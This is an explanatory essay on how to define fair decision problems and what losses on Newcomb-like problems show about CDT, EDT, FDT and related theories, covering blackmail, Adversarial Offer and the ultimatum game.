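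These requirements make the definition refer to itself, since a game is fair only if its players respond to games that are fair. orthonormal suggests ranking agents by how many games they can reason about and letting each respond only to agents of lower rank, but worries that this would exclude some interesting agents. The proposal also appears to admit Problem 1, as long as the simulated TDT agent counts as fair. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude Newcomb's Revenge, but this proposal would admit it because the demon responds to a choice in Newcomb's problem.

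*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) mathematically defines a class of problems called Newcomblike decision processes. In these, the reward and the next state depend on the current state, the act and the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each act in each state. Self-driving cars are one example. If other drivers know that a type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it, so careful driving slows the car more than an experiment on a few random days would suggest.

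Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller payoffs. If a policy one-boxes with probability q, the averages are:

- One-boxing: 10q
- Two-boxing: 10q + 5
- The whole policy: q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

For any fixed policy, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. But the policy that earns the most has q = 1, so the best plan is to always one-box.

Discrimination falls outside the class because its payoffs depend on more than the policy. Agent Simulates Predictor also falls outside it if its predictor treats two programs with the same policy differently. Problem 1 is one of the simplest members of the class, since the player's policy has no effect on the box.

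Bell and colleagues mostly add a continuity condition, under which a small change in the policy can change the rewards only slightly. They defend it by noting that Omega may be unable to read exact probabilities from the source code but can always estimate them by running the code repeatedly. The condition excludes a ten-box game in which Omega simulates the actual player, because a tiny change in the player's probabilities can move the prize. It doesn't exclude the original ten-box problem, where Omega simulates a TDT agent and the prize stays in box 1 whoever plays.

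A best policy always exists in a continuous process, but a learner may not find it. Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the reward for each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every act it still takes must be the best available given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, this means always two-boxing, which yields a reward of 5, whereas always one-boxing would yield 10.

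The result depends on Omega predicting the policy. If Omega instead predicts each act with a fixed accuracy, the act of one-boxing itself has a higher average payoff than two-boxing, and an ordinary learner can discover this by trying both. Two definitions that both count Newcomb's problem as fair can therefore reward different learners if Omega predicts the policy under one and each act under the other.

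Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a payoff and a record of what happened. The problem can call the procedure any number of times, on different situations, but can't read its source code. The definition therefore excludes versions of Discrimination and Agent Simulates Predictor that rely on reading the agent's code. It allows Problem 1, where Omega supplies its own TDT agent and calls the player's procedure only once.

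Demski also asks whether a problem is calibrated, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the problem match what happens when the agent faces it. The smoking lesion problem isn't calibrated for CDT agents. They all smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, so the story's correlation between smoking and the lesion can't hold among them. Demski thinks it is unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame the agent for a wrong answer.

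He offers two versions of this requirement, which differ over what Omega may imagine. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and Omega may decide what to put in the large one by imagining how the agent would react to seeing it full. "Observation calibration" allows this, while "subjective-state calibration" allows it only if the imagined agent realises that it may be imaginary. Problem 1 can satisfy either version if Omega describes the situation honestly, because a TDT agent can have entirely correct beliefs and still earn $1,000 less than its rivals.

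Demski finds that UDT supplies a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but not a single procedure that is best for all of them. UDT evaluates policies using the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. The problem doesn't provide this prior, so the procedure has to include the right one. Modal UDT likewise has to include the right axioms.

Kosoy's more recent work starts from what an agent could learn. Her theory, infra-Bayesianism, is for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the world exactly, as happens when the world contains a predictor at least as complex as the agent. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she said it solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and a very large class of similar problems in a fully mathematical way.

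The theory has its own fairness condition, which Kosoy calls pseudocausality. She describes it as weaker than the condition CDT needs and slightly stronger than the one FDT is supposed to need. It excludes the version of transparent Newcomb in which Omega fills the large box according to what the agent would do on seeing it full, but allows the version in which Omega considers what the agent would do on seeing it empty. The reason seems to be that in the first version, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the large one full never sees it full, so it never acts on the disposition that costs it the money. In the second version, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the large one empty does see it empty and takes both. Pseudocausality also allows the first version if Omega sometimes errs, because the agent then occasionally sees the full box.

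Kosoy handles Agent Simulates Predictor by having a weak predictor examine the agent in every round and fill the box only if it can confirm that the agent will one-box. An agent whose basic reasoning is simple enough can learn not to look up the prediction, because looking makes the agent harder to predict. This approach fails if even the agent's basic reasoning is too complex for the predictor to analyse. She accepts this restriction because there has to be some cutoff for what counts as a predictor.

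## What does failure on such a problem show about a decision theory?

Without an agreed definition of fairness, a theory's defenders can't simply dismiss the problems on which it loses, but they can still dispute what a loss proves. A common argument is that it proves nothing, because for every predictor that punishes a theory we can imagine another that rewards it.

### Do opposite problems cancel out?

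*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* develops this answer by pairing problems with their opposites. In Newcomb's Revenge, agents get $1,000,000 if they would two-box in Newcomb's problem, while in Newcomb's Apology they get it if they would one-box there. Likewise, a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who uses CDT is paired with one who gives it to anyone who uses FDT. We then give the problems weights that add up to 1 and score each theory by its weighted winnings.

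| Problem | Weight | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | n | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | r | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | a | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays CDT agents | c | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays FDT agents | f | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

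FDT's overall lead is

n × $999,000 + (a − r) × $1,000,000 + (f − c) × $1,000,000

If each problem has the same weight as its opposite, the last two terms are zero and FDT leads by n × $999,000. The post concludes that deception and direct discrimination don't affect the comparison, and that FDT does better on the remaining problems.

Equal weights are reasonable for someone who knows nothing about who builds such problems, since swapping the names of the two theories turns each problem into its opposite. But if nine out of ten such predictors favoured CDT, c would be nine times f and the terms wouldn't cancel. The post mentions no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method beats the others on average over every possible problem, and advises anyone who runs into such a theorem to adopt a prior. Equal weights are only one possible prior, and evidence could overturn them.

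The result also depends on which problems we pair. Schwarz can't say whether Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge is more likely. If we therefore weight them equally, FDT's $999,000 gain in the first nearly cancels its $1,000,000 loss in the second, and CDT comes out slightly ahead.

A defender of FDT can answer that the true opposite of Newcomb's problem is a game in which Omega fills the opaque box if it predicts two-boxing in that same game. FDT agents would then take both boxes and get $1,001,000, as CDT agents would. A commenter on the post similarly argues that FDT agents start two-boxing wherever one-boxing is obviously a bad decision. Reversing Omega's preference therefore doesn't offset what FDT agents gain in Newcomb's problem.

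In Problem 1, Omega fills the opaque box according to a fixed simulation. FDT trails CDT by $1,000 when Omega simulates an FDT agent, and the two theories tie when it simulates a CDT agent. How much this matters depends on the amount in the transparent box. If that box holds A dollars, with A below $1,000,000, FDT leads by $1,000,000 − A in Newcomb's problem and trails by A in Problem 1 with a simulated FDT agent. If those two cases are weighted equally, FDT leads overall only when A is below $500,000.

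Another commenter doubts that FDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem. Under the post's rules, agents can't tell whether they are real or simulated, so CDT agents have the reason to one-box that Neal described. Both theories would then earn $1,000,000, and with opposites weighted equally, neither would do better overall. The argument for FDT works only if CDT agents are sure they are real, and the rules give them no grounds for that.

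### Is the richer agent more rational?

A causal theorist can instead deny that earning more money makes an agent more rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) explains why Yudkowsky and Soares's paper did not convince him. Suppose someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay them $1. You will never face such a threat again, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, because a blackmailer who predicts well will mostly leave refusers alone. Schwarz considers this irrelevant, because you have already been threatened and can't change that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

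Whether FDT agents do better by refusing to pay depends on whom we compare. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything. Among all the blackmailer's potential targets, refusers may do better because he threatens so few of them.

Suppose exposure would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer demands d dollars from anyone he expects to pay, predicting correctly with probability p:

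- If you would pay, you lose p × d on average.
- If you would refuse, you lose (1 − p) × $100,000 on average.

Refusing a demand for $99,000 is the better policy if p is above about 50.3%. The threshold is about 99% for $1,000 and about 99.999% for $1. On these figures, a commenter was right to object in 2022 that FDT agents will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough, and Schwarz was also right to reply that they would refuse to pay $1 to some highly reliable but fallible blackmailer.

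Schwarz distinguishes what someone facing the threat should do from what an engineer should build. An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should take into account the threats that its disposition prevents. But FDT might still be a poor choice if someone wants to punish FDT agents by offering them only bad options. The engineer could also build a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, and blackmailers would leave it alone too. The commenter objected that changing what an agent wants in order to correct its choices gives up the distinction between goals and strategies.

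In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, you are deciding whether to have a child. You know having one would make you miserable, but you would rather live miserably than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, so an FDT agent has the child, while a CDT agent doesn't and has a much better life.

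One commenter replied that the comparison gives CDT agents better options, because an FDT agent can avoid misery only by not existing. But Procreation works much like Problem 1, with the father in the role of the simulated FDT agent. He made his decision long ago, and anyone now facing the choice can avoid misery by not having a child. Another commenter thought the story impossible, since the father's own existence didn't depend on his choice in the way yours does. Schwarz answered that you only need reason to believe he faced the same choice.

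The distinction between a rational act and a profitable disposition is a good defense of CDT in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't help much in Skalse's problem, DP(XDT), where the opaque box holds $2,000 unless the theory XDT permits taking it. In that problem, a follower of XDT who takes the transparent box for $1,000 makes a mistake even if we judge acts only by their effects.

### Can the right act depend on the agent's theory?

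Skalse considers whether XDT might choose rightly in DP(XDT) even though followers of its rival, YDT, earn more. A rational choice can earn less, as when someone declines to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. But that choice is rational only because the person doesn't know the ticket will win, and the agent in DP(XDT) has information that logically entails what is in the box.

Skalse offers a better defence of XDT. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and if it recommends the opaque box, they get nothing. XDT can't make a recommendation that earns them more, so the transparent box seems to be the right recommendation.

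But a follower of YDT takes the opaque box and gets $2,000, and that hardly seems wrong. If both agents choose correctly, then two agents with the same boxes and the same information should do opposite things because they follow different theories. Skalse doesn't see how to make this idea precise, and suspects it amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

Someone who accepts FDT's reasoning can explain the difference, because only a follower of XDT treats its own choice as determining what XDT permits. A causal theorist will reject this explanation, because neither agent can affect what is in the box. The explanation also makes it harder to compare XDT with YDT. If a theory's recommendation is right whenever it gets the theory's own followers the best outcome available to them, both theories pass, and we still don't know which one to follow.

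A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests judging acts and algorithms separately. On this view, CDT is about which act is most rational in a particular situation, while FDT and UDT are about which algorithm is most rational across all situations. A good algorithm could therefore recommend a bad act in DP(XDT) without contradiction. But to call it the best algorithm, we would have to weigh its losses in DP(XDT) against its gains in other situations.

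### Does the agent give money away?

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) think it unrealistic to demand that a theory's followers always earn the most, since a problem can be designed to pay agents for using a rival theory. They ask instead whether an agent voluntarily loses money when it could have walked away and lost nothing.

In their example, Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't foresee. Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of holding the money, so buying is worth

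0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent works with its beliefs about what the seller has already done. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted it would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted it would buy neither:

- Chance that box 1 holds $3: p₀ + p₂
- Chance that box 2 holds $3: p₀ + p₁

p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be 50% or more. The CDT agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so it buys a box. After seeing itself buy, it concludes that the box is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

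The seller needs only a slight edge over chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT agent will think one of them is worth at least $1.05, but the box it buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10 on average, or about 95 cents. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost.

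In an extended version, the loss is certain. The day before the sale, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT agent that foresees buying a box expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20, even though it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies that this argument applies CDT to beliefs the agent held before it began to deliberate. He prefers a version of CDT on which a choice must still look best when the agent makes it. Buying either box fails this test because the agent would then expect the money to be in the other one. Buying nothing also fails, since both boxes would then probably be full. Schwarz concludes that the agent should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent has at least an even chance of getting a full box and gains at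 least $0.50 on average, while EDT agents gain nothing.

This reply works only for agents that can be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. She could also leave both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to choose at random. Schwarz accepts that no choice is stable if the seller can foresee how the indecision ends. Intuitively, he thinks buying nothing is better than buying a box, but he could also understand the view that rationality gives no verdict here. On that view, CDT would avoid recommending a loss only because it would recommend nothing, while EDT gives sensible advice.

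CDT can also be repaired without giving up two-boxing. The buyer considers several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option. The buyer then buys neither box in Adversarial Offer but still takes both in Newcomb's problem. Adversarial Offer therefore counts more clearly against ordinary CDT than against two-boxing.

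Problem 1 and the ten-box problem look fairly harmless by the standard of voluntary loss, since the targeted agent never ends up poorer than it began. If Omega charged an entry fee, an agent that knew its own chances would refuse to pay more than it expected to win.

But whether a loss is voluntary can depend on when we start counting. In an example from the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she worked out on Monday what FDT would recommend on Friday, and would have paid only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. If Fred follows FDT, he hands over the $9. He gets nothing in return if we count from Friday, but if we count from Monday he ends up with $11 instead of $10. Adversarial Offer is a stronger case because a CDT agent loses 25 cents on average whenever we start counting.

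### Which problems will agents meet?

Oesterheld and Conitzer also have a practical reason for looking at voluntary losses. Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational might still stick with CDT because nobody expects to meet Newcomb's predictor in real life. But the seller in Adversarial Offer makes a profit, so she has a reason to set it up. Omega has no such reason to offer Problem 1, where it gives away at least $1,000,000 each time it simulates a TDT agent.

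Some people on LessWrong go further and argue that we should worry less about which problems are fair than about which ones agents will actually face. The weights in the table above would then be how often agents face each problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that this would probably favour FDT, because people often act on predictions of what others will do. An employer, for example, may hire only applicants she expects to work hard.

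A commenter objects that FDT agents wouldn't pay an ordinary human driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver reads facial expressions, which may be correlated with the passenger's choice, but he doesn't run the passenger's algorithm. If the commenter is right, everyday predictions give FDT less of an advantage than the post assumes. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT. He would still build a CDT agent that cares about others, since it would do well in most of the same situations and lose out only in cases like Newcomb's problem, which practically never arise.

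How often an agent meets a problem may also depend on its decision theory, because others respond to what they know about the agent. In the ultimatum game, for example, a Proposer offers a split of $10, and a Responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* compares CDT and EDT with logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. A CDT Responder accepts $1, so a Proposer who knows this offers $1. An LDT Responder may refuse anything below $9, and a CDT Proposer who can simulate it will then offer $9.

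*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses nearly the same game as Soares and Fallenstein. Each player names a sum (here a positive whole number of dollars) and gets it only if the two sums total at most $10. Suppose a rock with "$9" painted on it plays against an LDT agent. The agent's best reply is $1, so the rock gets $9. An LDT agent in the rock's place would face a copy of itself, and by symmetry it could average no more than $5.

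The post extends this into a proof that every agent X does worse than some rival in some game:

- If X always names $1 against the $9 rock, let the game be one against X. X averages at most $5 against its double, and the rock gets $9.
- If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, let the game be one against the rock. X averages less than $1, and a rock marked "$1" gets $1.

Unlike the theorems in provability logic, this proof also covers agents that choose at random.

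A commenter called the game against an LDT agent unfair because its payoffs depend on more than the number the player names. The LDT agent gives in to a natural rock, but not to an agent that decides to imitate one or to a robot that someone built to demand $9. Yudkowsky's reason is that nobody should reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, but if LDT agents gave in to every simple machine that demanded $9, other agents would turn themselves into such machines. He suggests giving in to a designed robot at most 55% of the time, so that it averages no more than 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, slightly less than it would get from an even split.

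The post's author answered that if a game against an LDT agent is unfair, then LDT shouldn't count as a fair agent either. The author compared doing otherwise to calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race because it can beat all the tortoises. The critic replied that a designer can't choose to make an AI a natural rock, and that a rock made to win this game would get slightly less than $5, so LDT does no worse than anything else the designer could have picked.

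The critic is right that the game fails the usual test, since two players who name $9 can get different amounts. But the unequal treatment comes from the opponent's use of LDT, so a defender who excludes the game as unfair has to exclude some games against agents that follow the recommended theory. LDT agents also can't avoid the proof's conclusion by treating all rocks alike. If they gave in to natural rocks only 55% of the time, they would average $0.55 per game against them, while a player who always named $1 would get $1.

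People also respond to the reason for an offer as well as its size. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, 96% of Responders accepted $5 and 20% accepted $1, so a Proposer averaged $4.80 by offering $5 and $1.80 by offering $1. Responders are far more likely to accept $2 when they know that the experimenter has barred the Proposer from offering more. An agent that bargains with people therefore needs good advice for games that fail a strict test of fairness.
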